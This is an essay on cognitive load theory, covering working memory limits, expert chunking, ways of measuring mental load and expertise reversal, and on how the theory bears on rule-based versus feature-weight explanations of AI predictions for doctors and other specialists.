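# Cognitive load theory and the design of explanations for human experts

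## Working memory, expertise and the measurement of mental load

The educational psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the late 1980s from studies of how students solve problems. The theory rests on the observation that people can hold and manipulate only a little information at once in working memory, and Sweller advised teachers not to waste that capacity. Designers have also taken these limits into account outside the classroom, for instance in car controls and the presentation of financial data (de Jong, 2010). More recently, designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have cited the theory as a reason to give doctors, analysts and other specialists short explanations, preferably in the form of rules. But the theory was developed from research on students, whereas specialists already know their subject.

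Suppose a hospital doctor on a night shift sees a warning that an AI system puts one patient's risk of deteriorating within 24 hours at 31 percent. One version of the software explains the warning with a rule that the risk is high if lactate (a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen) is above 4, systolic blood pressure is below 100 and age is above 65. Another version shows a chart that starts from the ward's average risk of 8 percent and has eight bars that add or subtract percentage points: lactate +11, blood pressure +7, age +4, heart rate +2, breathing rate +1, white cell count +1, sodium −1, temperature −2.

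A doctor may find a chart with eight bars easier to read than a rule with three conditions. The doctor may recognise the long bars at a glance as the familiar picture of a patient going into septic shock, but stumble over the rule because its cut-offs differ from the hospital's. Counting the items on the screen is therefore little help until we know what counts as one item for this particular reader, which requires a theory of memory. We also need a way to measure mental load. The doctor might report that the rule was easy only because there was no time to read it properly.

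### Working memory and chunks

In *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), the American psychologist George Miller concluded that immediate memory is limited by the number of items it holds, not the amount of information. He called these items chunks, meaning groups that a person handles as one unit. He had first guessed that the limit was a fixed amount of information, measured in bits (one bit settles one yes-or-no question). People can repeat back about seven decimal digits, which carry about 3.3 bits each, or 23 bits in total. If 23 bits were the limit, they could also repeat back 23 binary digits, at one bit each, or two or three words drawn at random from a list of a thousand, at about 10 bits each. They actually managed about nine binary digits and about five words. The information they held therefore ranged from about nine bits to about fifty, while the number of items varied much less.

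People can therefore hold more by packing more into each chunk. Miller's example was a trainee telegraph operator, who at first hears each dot and dash separately, then hears letters, then words and whole phrases. He also described how Sidney Smith taught people to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5 and 000 became 0. Five or ten minutes of study raised everyone's span, though by less than the arithmetic predicted. Smith then drilled himself at length and could repeat back about 40 binary digits. Miller's explanation was that the translation has to be almost automatic, or the person loses part of the next group while still naming the last. The difference between Smith and his volunteers therefore matters for anyone who hopes to help readers by regrouping information on a screen.

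The number seven has not held up. Miller himself suspected that its appearance in several unrelated tasks was a coincidence. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed experiments that kept people from grouping or rehearsing what they saw, for example by showing a large array too briefly or by making them repeat a single word aloud throughout. Under those conditions, people could hold three to five chunks, about four on average. *George Miller's magical number of immediate memory in retrospect* (Cowan, 2015) reprints an email in which Miller good-naturedly recalled the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon telling people that "George had the right idea, but the wrong number."

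The estimate of four is not settled either. Some laboratories still obtain five to seven, and Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments to find out why, giving the same people one task from each tradition. In the task behind many of the estimates near four, people look at coloured squares and judge whether one has changed. In the other, they press a learned key for each feature of a figure, and the average estimate was about one unit higher. Morra and colleagues think that both tasks measure the same capacity, but that comparing the squares uses up one unit, which a count of remembered squares leaves out. Other researchers reject fixed slots altogether and describe working memory as a resource that people can spread over many items, holding each less precisely. On that view, a reader who reaches the fifth condition of a rule holds all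 five a little less precisely.

None of these numbers can be used directly as a design limit such as "no more than four conditions". Cowan excluded tasks in which the material stays in view while people answer, because they can look back and refresh their memory, as a doctor can with an explanation on a screen. He also excluded tasks in which people must remember both the items and the intermediate results of their own work. A doctor applying a rule has to do this, remembering the lactate result while checking the blood pressure, and then remembering both. Looking back raises the practical limit and remembering intermediate results lowers it, and the laboratory figure can't be used to tell which effect is larger for a given display.

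The idea that a chunk depends on the reader does carry over. Cowan defines a chunk as a set of concepts with strong ties to one another and much weaker ties to whatever else the person has in mind at that moment. His example is the letters "fbicbsibmirs". A reader who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has four things to remember, while a reader who has never heard of any of them may have twelve.

### What expertise changes

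The classic evidence on how experts chunk information comes from chess. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) followed up work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found few differences in how masters and weaker players searched for moves. Masters considered about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but they could rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

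Chase and Simon tested the memory of three chess players: a master, a strong amateur (Class A) and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a middle-game position of 24 to 26 pieces, then tried to reconstruct it on an empty board. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters arranged the same pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master had no advantage. His advantage on real positions therefore came from years of familiarity with patterns that occur in real games and are rare on random boards, rather than from a larger working memory.

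To identify the patterns, Chase and Simon timed the gaps between players' placements of successive pieces. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other usually defended one another, stood side by side or shared a colour and type; across longer gaps, the relations were close to chance. They treated each run of quickly placed pieces as one chunk. The master's opening chunk in middle-game positions averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner, and over three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three familiar types: pawn chains, castled-king positions and clusters of pieces of one colour. On their account, working memory holds only a short label for each chunk, which the player uses to retrieve the contents from long-term memory.

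They expected every player to recall the same number of chunks, but the master recalled 7.7 per position, compared with 5.7 and 5.3 for the other two players. He may have combined the chunks into larger structures, or he may have inferred where some pieces were from his general knowledge of where they tend to stand. Three players were too few to conclude much more. Psychologists who later repeated the task with more players, and with boards on a computer screen, found fewer and much larger chunks. Players usually recalled no more than three, and masters' chunks had up to 15 pieces. These results fit a store with a small, fixed capacity better than the original data did.

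Cognitive load theorists call an organised pattern in long-term memory a schema. A doctor who sees high lactate, falling blood pressure and a racing heart has a schema for them and needs to keep in mind only something like "shock", while a first-day medical student has to keep all three in mind. The same explanation may therefore be demanding for one reader and almost effortless for another, so nobody can judge its load from its length.

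In the chess experiments, expertise helped only when the pieces stood in arrangements that the expert knew. Explanations may also arrange information in ways that are unfamiliar to experts. A feature chart normally sorts its bars by size, which can put sodium between two measurements that a doctor always reads as a pair, and a machine-learned rule may join conditions that no textbook joins. In both cases, the doctor may be closer to a chess master looking at a random board than to one looking at a real position. The chess experiments cannot show that this happens with explanations, but they do show that an expert's advantage can vanish completely. De Groot also estimated that a player could place more than 44 percent of the pieces correctly just by setting up a typical position, so an expert who seems to remember an explanation very well may partly be filling in what such explanations usually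 contain.

### Experts, rules, weights and faithfulness

A domain expert has professional training and experience in the subject of the decision, but need not know anything about AI. Examples include the night-shift doctor, a loan officer who reviews credit applications and an analyst who sorts security alerts. Their schemas concern patients, borrowers and intrusions, and they may be complete beginners at reading a chart of model weights.

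Rule-like explanations take an if-then form and come in three common shapes. A single rule is a set of conditions with one outcome, like the three-condition rule on the doctor's screen. In a rule list the order matters, as in "if systolic pressure is below 90, high risk; otherwise, if lactate is above 4 and age above 65, high risk; otherwise, low risk." A reader who reaches the last line has to remember that none of the earlier ones applied. A decision tree is a branching series of questions. Is lactate above 4? If so, is systolic pressure below 100? If not, is the breathing rate above 24? Each patient follows one path, so a doctor using a tree with thirty branches may need to check only three or four things for a given patient, but would need all thirty branches to understand the whole model.

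A feature-weight explanation, like the chart with eight bars, shows how much each input raised or lowered the result. It contains no cut-offs, so the doctor cannot tell directly from it at what lactate value the warning would have disappeared.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually does. When the rule is itself the model, the explanation is faithful by construction. In other systems, a program derives a rule afterwards to imitate a more complicated model. Suppose such a rule gives the same answer as the model for 920 patients out of 1,000. For the other 80, the doctor reads a reason that would have led to a different result. The explanation may be unfaithful even for the 920, because two procedures can reach the same answer in different ways. For example, the model may have relied on the fact that somebody ordered a lactate test at three in the morning,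 while the rule uses the lactate value.

Feature weights can also mislead. If a model raises the alarm only when lactate is high and blood pressure is low, and the alarm counts as a score of 1, a chart that splits the credit equally will show +0.5 for each. A doctor might reasonably infer that correcting the blood pressure would halve the score, when it would actually bring the score to 0. An if-then rule describes this model accurately, but a chart of weights would better suit a model that adds up dozens of small contributions. Comparing the mental load of two formats means little if one leaves out part of what the model does, because omissions can themselves reduce load.

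### Measuring load

Paas, Van Merrienboer and Adam (1994), in *Measurement of Cognitive Load in Instructional Research*, explain that performance alone is not enough to show whether a task overloads people. People can make up for a harder task by trying harder, so their scores may hold steady while their effort rises, and the trouble appears only when something else demands attention. They therefore distinguish the mental load a task imposes, the mental effort a person puts in, and the person's performance. They sort measures of effort into ratings, physiological signals, and indices drawn from the task or the performance.

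The rating scale used by Paas and colleagues is a single question. After each problem, people rate how much mental effort they invested, from 1 ("very, very low mental effort") to 9 ("very, very high mental effort"). Fred Paas adapted it from an older scale of perceived difficulty. The ratings had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect) of 0.90 in a study of 42 students learning statistics and 0.82 in a second study, on the programming of machine tools. As expected, average ratings rose from 2.4 on the practice problems to 4.4 on the most unfamiliar test problems in the statistics study, and from 3.8 to 5.7 in the machine-tool study. Paas and colleagues acknowledged that their data did not allow them to test validity, meaning whether the ratings really measure effort. They had to assume that people can observe their own thinking, and that people who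 tend to give high or low ratings are evenly spread across the groups.

A single question about mental effort takes a few seconds to answer, so a busy doctor might tolerate it after each case, but the rating doesn't show what caused the effort. A rating of 7 may come from the explanation, a puzzling case or fatigue during a night shift.

The NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), developed by Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland at NASA's Ames Research Center, is a longer questionnaire used for work of all kinds. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers either average the six ratings or weight them by asking people to choose the more important scale in each possible pair. The separate ratings are useful because they can distinguish an explanation that frustrates people from one that rushes them. Averaging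 can hide the effect a study is looking for. If a chart raises mental demand by 30 points out of 100 relative to a rule, and the other five ratings stay the same, the unweighted average rises by only 5. Physical demand means little for someone reading a screen, yet it makes up a sixth of that average. The performance scale records how well people believe they did, so someone misled by a bad explanation may rate their performance as excellent.

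Neither questionnaire separates effort that the content requires from effort that the presentation causes, and most of the theory's practical advice depends on that distinction. *Development of an instrument for measuring different types of cognitive load* (Leppink, Paas and colleagues, 2013) presents a ten-item questionnaire designed to separate them. Its items ask about the complexity of the topic, unclear explanations and how much the activity added to the learner's understanding. *Effects of pairs of problems and examples on task performance* (Leppink, Paas and colleagues, 2014) reports that the answers of 108 language learners and 174 people at a statistics lecture fell into three groups. But after a further experiment, Leppink and colleagues claimed only that a modified version could help to distinguish load from content and load from presentation. They came to regard the third kind,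 the effort of learning itself, as part of dealing with the content. Such items are awkward to use with experts, because a doctor who reports that an explanation was needlessly confusing has to judge how simple it could have been, and few doctors have seen the alternatives.

Dual-task tests avoid self-report. While people read the explanation, they also do a trivial task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds, and the experimenter measures how much slower they become. If the doctor takes 400 milliseconds to press the key when doing nothing else, 480 while reading the rule and 620 while reading the chart, then the chart left less spare capacity than the rule. This method comes closest to the theory's picture of a small shared store. However, it works only if people keep giving the main task priority. Some will ignore the tones, others will neglect the explanation, and the tone itself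 adds to the load. The method would also be hard to use on a real ward.

People's pupils widen when they think hard, and a camera can record this many times a second without interrupting them. The recording can show when the effort occurred, which a rating at the end cannot. But pupils also widen in dim light and with excitement, so a bright chart next to a dark block of text may produce a difference in pupil size unrelated to thought. Correlations between such bodily signals and load have tended to weaken outside controlled laboratories, and the signals can be poor measures even in the laboratory. Paas and colleagues recorded their students' heartbeats, expecting one component of the variation in heart rate to shrink with effort. They found the method neither reliable nor sensitive enough, whereas the nine-point scale was both.

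Response time is easy to collect because the software already logs it, but it is hard to interpret as a measure of load. People may answer slowly because they are struggling or being careful, and quickly because they understood at once or did not look. Researchers have recently begun to estimate load from transcripts of experts' conversations with chatbots, where the same behavior can also have different causes.

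### When a low rating is bad news

Low effort ratings are ambiguous in the same way as quick answers, and this follows from the definition of effort. Paas and colleagues define it as the mental capacity a person actually allocates to a task, which depends partly on motivation and on the person's own standard of good work. A doctor who understood the rule instantly will circle 2, and so will a doctor who saw eight bars, decided not to read them and went by the headline number. Paas and colleagues also note that people who are often overloaded may lose motivation, so the least readable explanation in a study could well receive some of the lowest effort ratings.

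Refining the scale cannot fix this, because both doctors report their effort accurately. But only the doctor who understood the rule can later answer a question about it, such as whether the warning would still have appeared with a blood pressure of 110. A study that reports low effort without such a test has not shown that its explanations were easy to understand.

Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer had proposed in 1993 to put the two kinds of evidence into a single score, which they called efficiency:

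E = (z-score of performance − z-score of effort) / √2

A z-score is the distance of a result from the average of everyone in the experiment, measured in standard deviations. Converting both measures to z-scores lets a researcher subtract a nine-point effort rating from a percentage of correct answers. On a graph with effort on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, E is a group's perpendicular distance from the diagonal where the two z-scores are equal, and it is positive for groups above the diagonal. The √2 in the formula comes from calculating this distance.

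Suppose two explanation formats, a rule and a chart, lead to equally accurate decisions, each with a performance z-score of 0.5, but the effort z-scores are −0.3 for the rule and 0.4 for the chart. The efficiency score E is then (0.5 + 0.3) / 1.414, or about 0.57, for the rule and (0.5 − 0.4) / 1.414, or about 0.07, for the chart. Comparing accuracy alone would miss that readers of the chart put in more effort for the same result.

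Z-scores average zero across all participants, so the two formats can both score 0.5 on performance only if other participants did worse. If there was one further group of the same size, such as doctors given no explanation, its performance must have been −1.0 and its effort −0.1, which gives an E of about −0.64. Replacing that group with a better one would change every score in the study, even if the doctors reading the rule and the chart did nothing differently. E can therefore rank the formats within one experiment, but comparing a 0.57 in one study with a 0.3 in another is meaningless.

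A bigger problem for medicine is that the formula treats one standard deviation of accuracy as worth exactly one standard deviation of effort. A group with poor performance (−0.6) and very little effort (−0.7) has an E of about 0.07, the same as the careful readers of the chart. Students with a long syllabus may reasonably accept lower accuracy for less effort, but few hospitals would, so a study with doctors should report accuracy and effort separately as well as in combination.

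The formula also assumes that the person produced the performance being scored. That was true of Paas's students, who solved their own problems. A doctor with an AI adviser can accept its recommendations without working through the case. If the system is right nine times out of ten, that doctor will be 90 percent accurate with an effort rating of 1, whatever explanation was on the screen. For E to describe the explanation, researchers have to score something that the doctor can't get from the advice alone. One candidate is forward simulation, in which the doctor uses the explanation to predict what the model will output for a new patient.

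## The argument for minimising extraneous load

The case for short, rule-like explanations rests on distinguishing the mental effort a subject requires from the effort a poor presentation adds. Sweller arrived at this distinction by studying students who solved their practice problems but learned little from them.

### From problem solving to kinds of load

In *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), Sweller tried to explain why ordinary practice at solving problems seemed a poor way to acquire schemas, the main thing that distinguishes expert problem solvers from beginners. He blamed the beginner's usual method, means-ends analysis, in which people compare where they are with where they want to be and look for a step that narrows the gap. The search takes a lot of processing capacity, leaving less for learning.

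Suppose a car accelerates uniformly from rest for one minute and reaches 2 kilometres per minute, and a student has to find how far it has travelled. If she works backwards from the question, she recalls that distance is average speed times time, sees that she needs the average speed, works it out as 1 kilometre per minute and returns to the question to answer 1 kilometre. Meanwhile, she has to keep in mind the question, the given numbers, the formula and the subgoal of finding the average speed. If the teacher instead asks her to calculate whatever she can, she has no distant goal to remember and can work forward from the given numbers one step at a time. Sweller and a colleague reported in 1982 that students learn more from these "goal-free" problems.

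By 1998, Sweller, van Merriënboer and Paas were dividing the load on a learner into three kinds. Intrinsic load comes from the content itself and depends on what the learner already knows. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, and a better presentation could remove it without losing any content. Germane load is the effort that goes into building schemas.

Two decades later, Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, revised this account. They had assumed that when a better design cut extraneous load, germane load replaced it. Total load would then have stayed the same, but in numerous studies it fell. In the 2019 version, germane load is no longer a separate source of load. The term describes the working memory used for the content instead of the presentation. That leaves designers with intrinsic and extraneous load, and they can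 lower intrinsic load only by changing the content or waiting until the reader knows more.

### Elements that interact

Content is demanding when it has high element interactivity, meaning that a person has to hold many pieces of information in mind at once to understand it. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, contrast learning chemical symbols with solving an equation. A student can learn that Na stands for sodium without knowing that Cl stands for chlorine, so the symbols are tedious to learn but light on working memory. By their count, solving 3x = 9 involves 15 elements for a beginner, one for each symbol in the lines 3x = 9, 3x/3 = 9/3 and x = 3, because the lines make sense only together. A person who knows some algebra retrieves the procedure from long-term memory and handles far fewer elements.

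Twenty independent facts about a patient may be easier to take in than three conditions that matter only in combination. The number of interacting elements also depends on what the reader already knows, so Sweller and colleagues call measures of complexity that ignore the reader's knowledge "largely useless".

Cognitive load theorists first used element interactivity only to explain intrinsic load. In 2010 Sweller argued that extraneous load works the same way, because a bad presentation adds elements that the reader has to hold in mind at once. If one part of an explanation refers to another without showing where to find it, the reader has to remember the first part while searching for the second. The subject doesn't require this search, and a better layout would remove it.

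### The argument and when it applies

Applied to explanations, the argument runs as follows.

1. Working memory can process only a few new, interacting elements at once.
2. Elements that a person has already organised into a schema count as one.
3. An explanation takes up some of this capacity because of its content (intrinsic load) and some because of its presentation (extraneous load).
4. The two demands add up.
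5. If the total exceeds the reader's capacity, understanding suffers.
6. A designer can change the presentation without changing the content.

Designers should therefore remove extraneous load, above all where the content is demanding for the people who will read it.

On the first premise, Paas, Renkl and Sweller (2003), in *Cognitive Load Theory and Instructional Design*, suggest that the limit may be as low as two or three elements when they are new and interact, below Cowan's estimate of about four chunks. The fifth premise determines when the argument has force. Suppose a reader can handle four elements. If the content takes one and a cluttered display adds two, the total is three, and tidying the display will not improve understanding. If the content takes three, the same clutter brings the total to five, and removing one unnecessary element brings it back within the limit.

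*Why Some Material Is Difficult to Learn* (Sweller and Chandler, 1994) includes among its basic assumptions that extraneous load may not matter much when intrinsic load is low. So the theory gives no reason to shorten an explanation that its readers already handle comfortably. But whether they can handle it may depend on how tired they are. Sweller and his co-authors used to treat each person's working memory capacity as fixed, but by 2019 they had accepted evidence that it shrinks after sustained mental effort and recovers with rest. For example, a doctor who can easily follow a display at the start of a night shift may struggle with it at five in the morning.

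Cognitive load theory supports rules more clearly for people who have to apply them than for people who have to judge them. If every condition of a rule has to hold, the reader can check the conditions one at a time, without adding anything up, and stop at the first failure. Applying even a long rule therefore involves few interacting elements. Understanding the rule is harder, because the reader has to consider all the conditions at once to explain why together they make a patient high-risk, or to say which patients the rule will miss.

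### A rule and a score, step by step

In this invented example, a hospital's model gives each patient points for six measurements and raises a warning at 8 points or more. The software can show the doctor either the whole score or the three-condition rule from the night-shift doctor's screen. The table lists what a newcomer to the subject has to hold in mind at each step for one patient, assuming both the explanation and the patient's results stay in view.

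| Check | Patient | Points if true | Held in mind for the rule | Held in mind for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate above 4 | 4.6 | +3 | value, cut-off (2) | value, cut-off (2) |
| Systolic pressure below 100 | 94 | +3 | value, cut-off (2) | value, cut-off, total of 3 (3) |
| Age above 65 | 71 | +2 | value, cut-off (2) | value, cut-off, total of 6 (3) |
| Heart rate above 110 | 96 | +2 | finished | value, cut-off, total of 8 (3) |
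| Breathing rate above 24 | 26 | +1 | | value, cut-off, total of 8 (3) |
| White cell count below 11 | 7 | −2 | | value, cut-off, total of 9 (3) |
| Total of 8 or more | | | | total of 7, threshold (2) |

Doctors who use the rule don't need to remember the earlier results, because they would have stopped if a condition had failed. Doctors who use the score must hold one more element in mind at most steps, the running total. The difference at any one moment is small, but the total changes from row to row, and a doctor who loses it has to start again. Stopping early isn't safe, since this patient reaches 8 points after three rows and still finishes below the threshold.

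Neither format would overload someone with nothing else to think about. If the doctor is also wondering whether a drug explains the low blood pressure, the score may exceed working memory while the rule still fits. The absolute numbers mean little because they depend on the choice of unit. Counting every symbol, as Chen and colleagues did with the equation, would make the numbers in both columns several times larger.

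The score's extra load is also easy to remove. Chen and colleagues mention that people can lower a task's load by writing down some of the interacting elements, and here the software could print the running total beside each row while keeping all six rows. The example therefore favours the rule only if the score leaves the arithmetic to the reader.

A specialist with a schema for shock can process the rule as a single element, where the newcomer needed three separate comparisons. She also recognises the pattern in the first three rows of the score, but the points are not part of her schema, so she still has to add 3, 3 and 2 and work through the remaining rows. If the software prints the total, most of the rule's advantage disappears. Unlike the rule, the score also lets her see that the model treated a normal white cell count as reassuring, and she may disagree.

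She would lose this advantage if the cut-offs were unfamiliar. If they were lactate above 3.7, systolic pressure below 104 and age above 58, she would have to check each result against its cut-off, just as the newcomer does.

### Three predictions

Three testable predictions follow from this reasoning. First, for readers who are new to the conditions, a shorter rule should take less effort than a longer rule of the same form. Second, that advantage should shrink as readers gain expertise, and may even reverse, a pattern that education researchers call expertise reversal. Third, the familiarity of the conditions should matter more than their number, so a specialist should find five conditions that match a textbook picture easier than two that no textbook combines.

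The most informative test would vary length and familiarity separately by having specialists read short and long rules made of familiar or unfamiliar conditions. If their effort depended on the number of conditions regardless of familiarity, schemas would be reducing effort much less than the theory predicts. Designers who cite the theory in favour of short rules rely on its prediction about length, but their readers are usually specialists, for whom expertise and familiarity should matter more.

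### Clutter and content

It is easy to confuse reducing extraneous load with shortening the explanation, and this is the main mistake in applying the theory. Shortening an explanation may remove clutter, which is the aim, but it may also remove content, which lowers the intrinsic load by explaining less.

The invented score shows how easily this can happen. If we delete its last three rows, a patient can reach 8 points only by meeting all three remaining conditions, which is exactly the three-condition rule. The rule is easier to read, but it is a different model. Six yes-or-no checks allow 64 combinations, and the rule and the score disagree on six of them. The score gives a warning for ten combinations. The rule misses four of these and gives a warning for two others, one of which is the combination of the patient in the table. A doctor who read the rule as an explanation of the model would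 wrongly believe that the model rated this patient as high-risk. Printing the total, putting the rows in the order in which doctors usually read them and spelling out abbreviations would all reduce load without changing any answer.

Paas, Renkl and Sweller, who founded the theory, write that the only way to lower a task's intrinsic load by design is to choose a simpler task that omits some interacting elements. They warn that this compromises sophisticated understanding, though it may be unavoidable with very complex material, and they expect the teacher to add the missing elements later. The software on a ward may never add them, and may show the same shortened rule every night for years.

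Whether something counts as clutter also depends on what the reader is trying to do. A doctor who has five warnings and must choose which patient to see first may not need the breathing rate, but a doctor who suspects that the warning is wrong may need it as evidence. Designers of teaching software face a similar problem. In *LINK*, a library of 27 recurring interface patterns drawn from 65 learning applications, Lyon, Pea and colleagues (2026) note that a simpler interface can reduce extraneous demands but also remove work that is central to the learning goal.

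### A decision tree that is hard to read

Fox and Fortes Rey (2024), in *A Cognitive Load Theory (CLT) Analysis of Machine Learning Explainability, Transparency, Interpretability*, applied the theory to algebraic machine learning, which ought to be easy to explain. It combines rules people define in advance with learning from data, and its models have only three layers: inputs, small components called atoms, and outputs. In their example, the model detects signs of depression from measurements of how 222 people walk, 113 of whom showed such signs. A reader can understand a single atom, but a finished model may contain thousands, so Fox and Fortes Rey turned to a decision tree built from the atoms, which uses everyday words such as walking speed and arm swing. They concluded that the tree could still impose a high load.

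The test at the top of the tree is "(headPosture > 1.18) ≤ 0.5". The part in brackets is an atom, which is 1 if the person's head-posture measurement is above 1.18 and 0 otherwise, so the reader has to work through one inequality inside another to find out which branch to follow. Fox and Fortes Rey send people who have the atom to the left. Under the usual convention for such trees, cases that pass the test go left, so people with the atom would go right, because 1 is greater than 0.5. This discrepancy gives some support to Fox and Fortes Rey's complaint.

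Further down, one atom is present if any of three conditions holds: head posture is at most 1.21, head posture is above 1.22, or right stride height is above −0.7. Fox and Fortes Rey point out that the reader has to consider two intervals of one variable, a second variable and an "or" within a single node, and then connect the result with the nodes above and below.

Most of this load is extraneous. The atom is absent only if all three conditions fail, which happens when head posture is above 1.21 but no higher than 1.22 and stride height is −0.7 or lower. A designer could write that in the node without losing any information. A clinician would then notice that the branch depends on a range of head posture only 0.01 units wide, which the original wording hides. In a sample of 222 people, a range that narrow looks more like noise than a fact about how depressed people walk.

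Fox and Fortes Rey also looked at three ways of explaining how a model classifies an image. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs, LIME approximates the model near the case with a simpler one, and CIU estimates how much an input matters given the values of the others. In their SHAP example, the viewer has to relate an image to two diagrams and a long scale, which should split attention and raise the load. In an earlier user study by other researchers, the SHAP group took significantly longer than the LIME group, as the theory predicts. The CIU group, whose display had the least clutter, answered more questions correctly, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the benefit to understanding remains unproven.

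Their paper is a perspective article without new data, and they judged the load of the gait tree by inspecting it. According to the theory, inspection cannot establish how hard the tree is for a given reader, because a physiotherapist who works with gait measurements every day might take in several of them as one pattern. The physiotherapist would still have no schema for "≤ 0.5". Fox and Fortes Rey also suggest, more speculatively, that people who face a demanding explanation may give up on it or notice only what fits their existing beliefs. Explanations that contradict the reader therefore need to be as clear as possible, while others can be more difficult.

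### From learning to deciding

The students in Sweller's early work often reached the right answer. Means-ends analysis is an effective way to solve a problem, but Sweller argued that students learned less when they used it. A doctor deciding about one patient in the middle of the night isn't trying to learn a general lesson, so the 1988 argument alone gives no reason to expect a worse decision.

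The later version of the theory carries over better, because the limits of working memory apply to any kind of thinking. Sweller and colleagues say that the theory shares several principles with models of mental workload, which deal with performance at work instead of learning. An overloaded doctor can skip a condition or lose the running total, much as a student can. But the argument then needs the further premise that people decide worse when they do not understand the explanation. This may be false in a particular case. A doctor can ignore the explanation and still decide well, because they know enough without it or because the AI's advice happens to be right.

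Overload may also be less common at work than in the classroom experiments. In a 2010 review of the theory, the educational researcher Ton de Jong observed that people outside the laboratory avoid overload by doing one thing after another and by making notes, which most of the experiments prevented. A well-known finding is that students learn more from a diagram if they hear the accompanying text than if they have to read it, but this advantage disappeared in several studies that let students set their own pace. Doctors can usually set their own pace too if an explanation stays on the screen. De Jong accepted that the theory applies to complex tasks under severe time pressure, such as flying a fighter plane. A doctor with a deteriorating patient may sometimes be in a similar position, but a loan officer with a file and a notepad rarely is.

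Experts who use an AI system for months also learn about it, even if nobody intends them to. They learn which patients the model gets wrong and which inputs it weights too heavily. The original theory applies directly to this kind of learning, and an explanation that allows a quick decision may teach experts very little about the model over a year. Designers would have to decide whether they want quick decisions or long-term learning before they could say what counts as extraneous.

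### The objection that the theory explains everything

De Jong's main criticism was that researchers could fit the theory to any result. If students with a higher load learned more, researchers could conclude that the extra load was germane, and if they learned less, that it was extraneous. He called the definitions close to a tautology, in which good load is good and bad load is bad. One of his examples was a study of training on a simulated distillery. Varied practice led to better performance on new problems, as the theory's supporters would expect, but the trainees did not report the higher load that was supposed to explain it.

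He also doubted that the three kinds of load could be separated. Intrinsic load was a property of the material and germane load a property of the learner's activity, so it was unclear how they could be added together. When students relate a graph to a formula containing the same information, the redundancy should count as extraneous load, yet relating the two may give them the understanding the teacher wants. And although the theory is about overload, which is an absolute limit, studies measured only whether one group reported more load than another, so both groups might have been overloaded, or neither. For the same reason, nobody can check directly whether the total in the fifth premise exceeds a particular reader's capacity.

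The 2019 revision answers part of this criticism. Since germane load is no longer a separate source of load, researchers can less easily use it to explain an awkward result. The remaining division between content and presentation is close to what de Jong had suggested. Researchers can also count interacting elements before an experiment, so they can commit to a prediction.

The reply works less well for experts. Chen and colleagues admit that while the structure of the material is easy to count, researchers can only estimate what a person already knows, using teachers' judgements or knowledge tests. If a cardiologist struggles with a rule that looked familiar, researchers can easily conclude afterwards that it was unfamiliar, and so make the theory fit any result. They can prevent this by asking other cardiologists beforehand which conditions belong together and predicting the load from their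 answers.

### Effort that helps

The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow people down during practice but help them later remember or apply what they learned. Common examples are spacing out practice sessions, mixing different types of problem and testing oneself instead of rereading. If effort can be good for learning, making everything easy looks wrong.

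This is a serious objection to minimising load as such, but the theory's argument concerns extraneous load, and cognitive load researchers had found a desirable difficulty of their own. Paas and van Merriënboer gave students geometry problems that were either similar to one another or varied. They expected variety to increase the load, which would help students who studied worked examples, where each solution is already written out, because they had capacity to spare. Students who had to solve the problems themselves would do worse with variety. The results matched this prediction. They had made it in advance, which de Jong's criticism suggests cognitive load researchers seldom do.

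In *The evolution of cognitive load theory and its application to medical education*, Leppink and van den Heuvel (2015) list "a lower load is always better for learning" among the misconceptions that mislead medical educators. *Evidence-based teaching*, a more recent review of the theory in medical education, still treats reducing extraneous load as a key goal but adds that doing so can have negative consequences if teachers ignore the circumstances in which people are learning.

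It is hard for designers to recognise useful effort before they remove it. In the invented score, adding up the points is probably useless effort, because the software can do it perfectly and the doctor learns nothing from it. Asking doctors to write down their own estimate of the risk before they see the model's is also extra work, but it makes them think about the patient. Researchers have tested similar measures to protect against overreliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. A designer who looked only at effort ratings would remove both steps.

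## Teaching experiments with beginners and more advanced learners

Cognitive load theory predicts that guidance that eases the load on a beginner's working memory will help less when the learner already has the relevant schemas. Education researchers tested this prediction on schoolchildren, trade apprentices and university students long before designers applied the theory to AI. Early experiments compared ways of teaching beginners and found large gains from careful presentation. Later experiments followed people as they became more skilled, or gave the same material to professionals, and found that some methods that had helped beginners led to worse results.

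### Gains for beginners

A worked example for making *a* the subject of (a + b)/c = d might show the line a + b = cd, followed by a = cd − b. In 1985 Sweller and Graham Cooper published five experiments on algebra teaching. The first showed that more experienced students were better at remembering equations, and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different methods, much as chess masters recognise positions.

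The other four experiments compared studying worked examples with the usual practice of solving problems. Students in the worked-example groups alternated between studying a solution and solving a similar problem because, as Manson and Ayres explain, Sweller and Cooper thought that students who only read would lose motivation. According to the researcher Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper, the fifth experiment found that with study time held equal, students who had studied worked examples took about half as long to solve similar problems on the test and made a fifth as many errors. The advantage did not seem to extend to problems that differed from the ones they had studied, so they had probably acquired little more than a schema for one type of problem.

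Critics objected that unaided problem solving is a weak comparison for worked examples, since students who get stuck receive no help. Two experiments in *The worked-example effect* therefore compared two versions of a Cognitive Tutor, a program that supports students while they solve problems. One version also contained worked examples that left more and more of the steps to the student. In the first experiment, students with examples reached about the same skill and understanding as the others in less time. In the second, they again saved time and also gained a deeper conceptual understanding.

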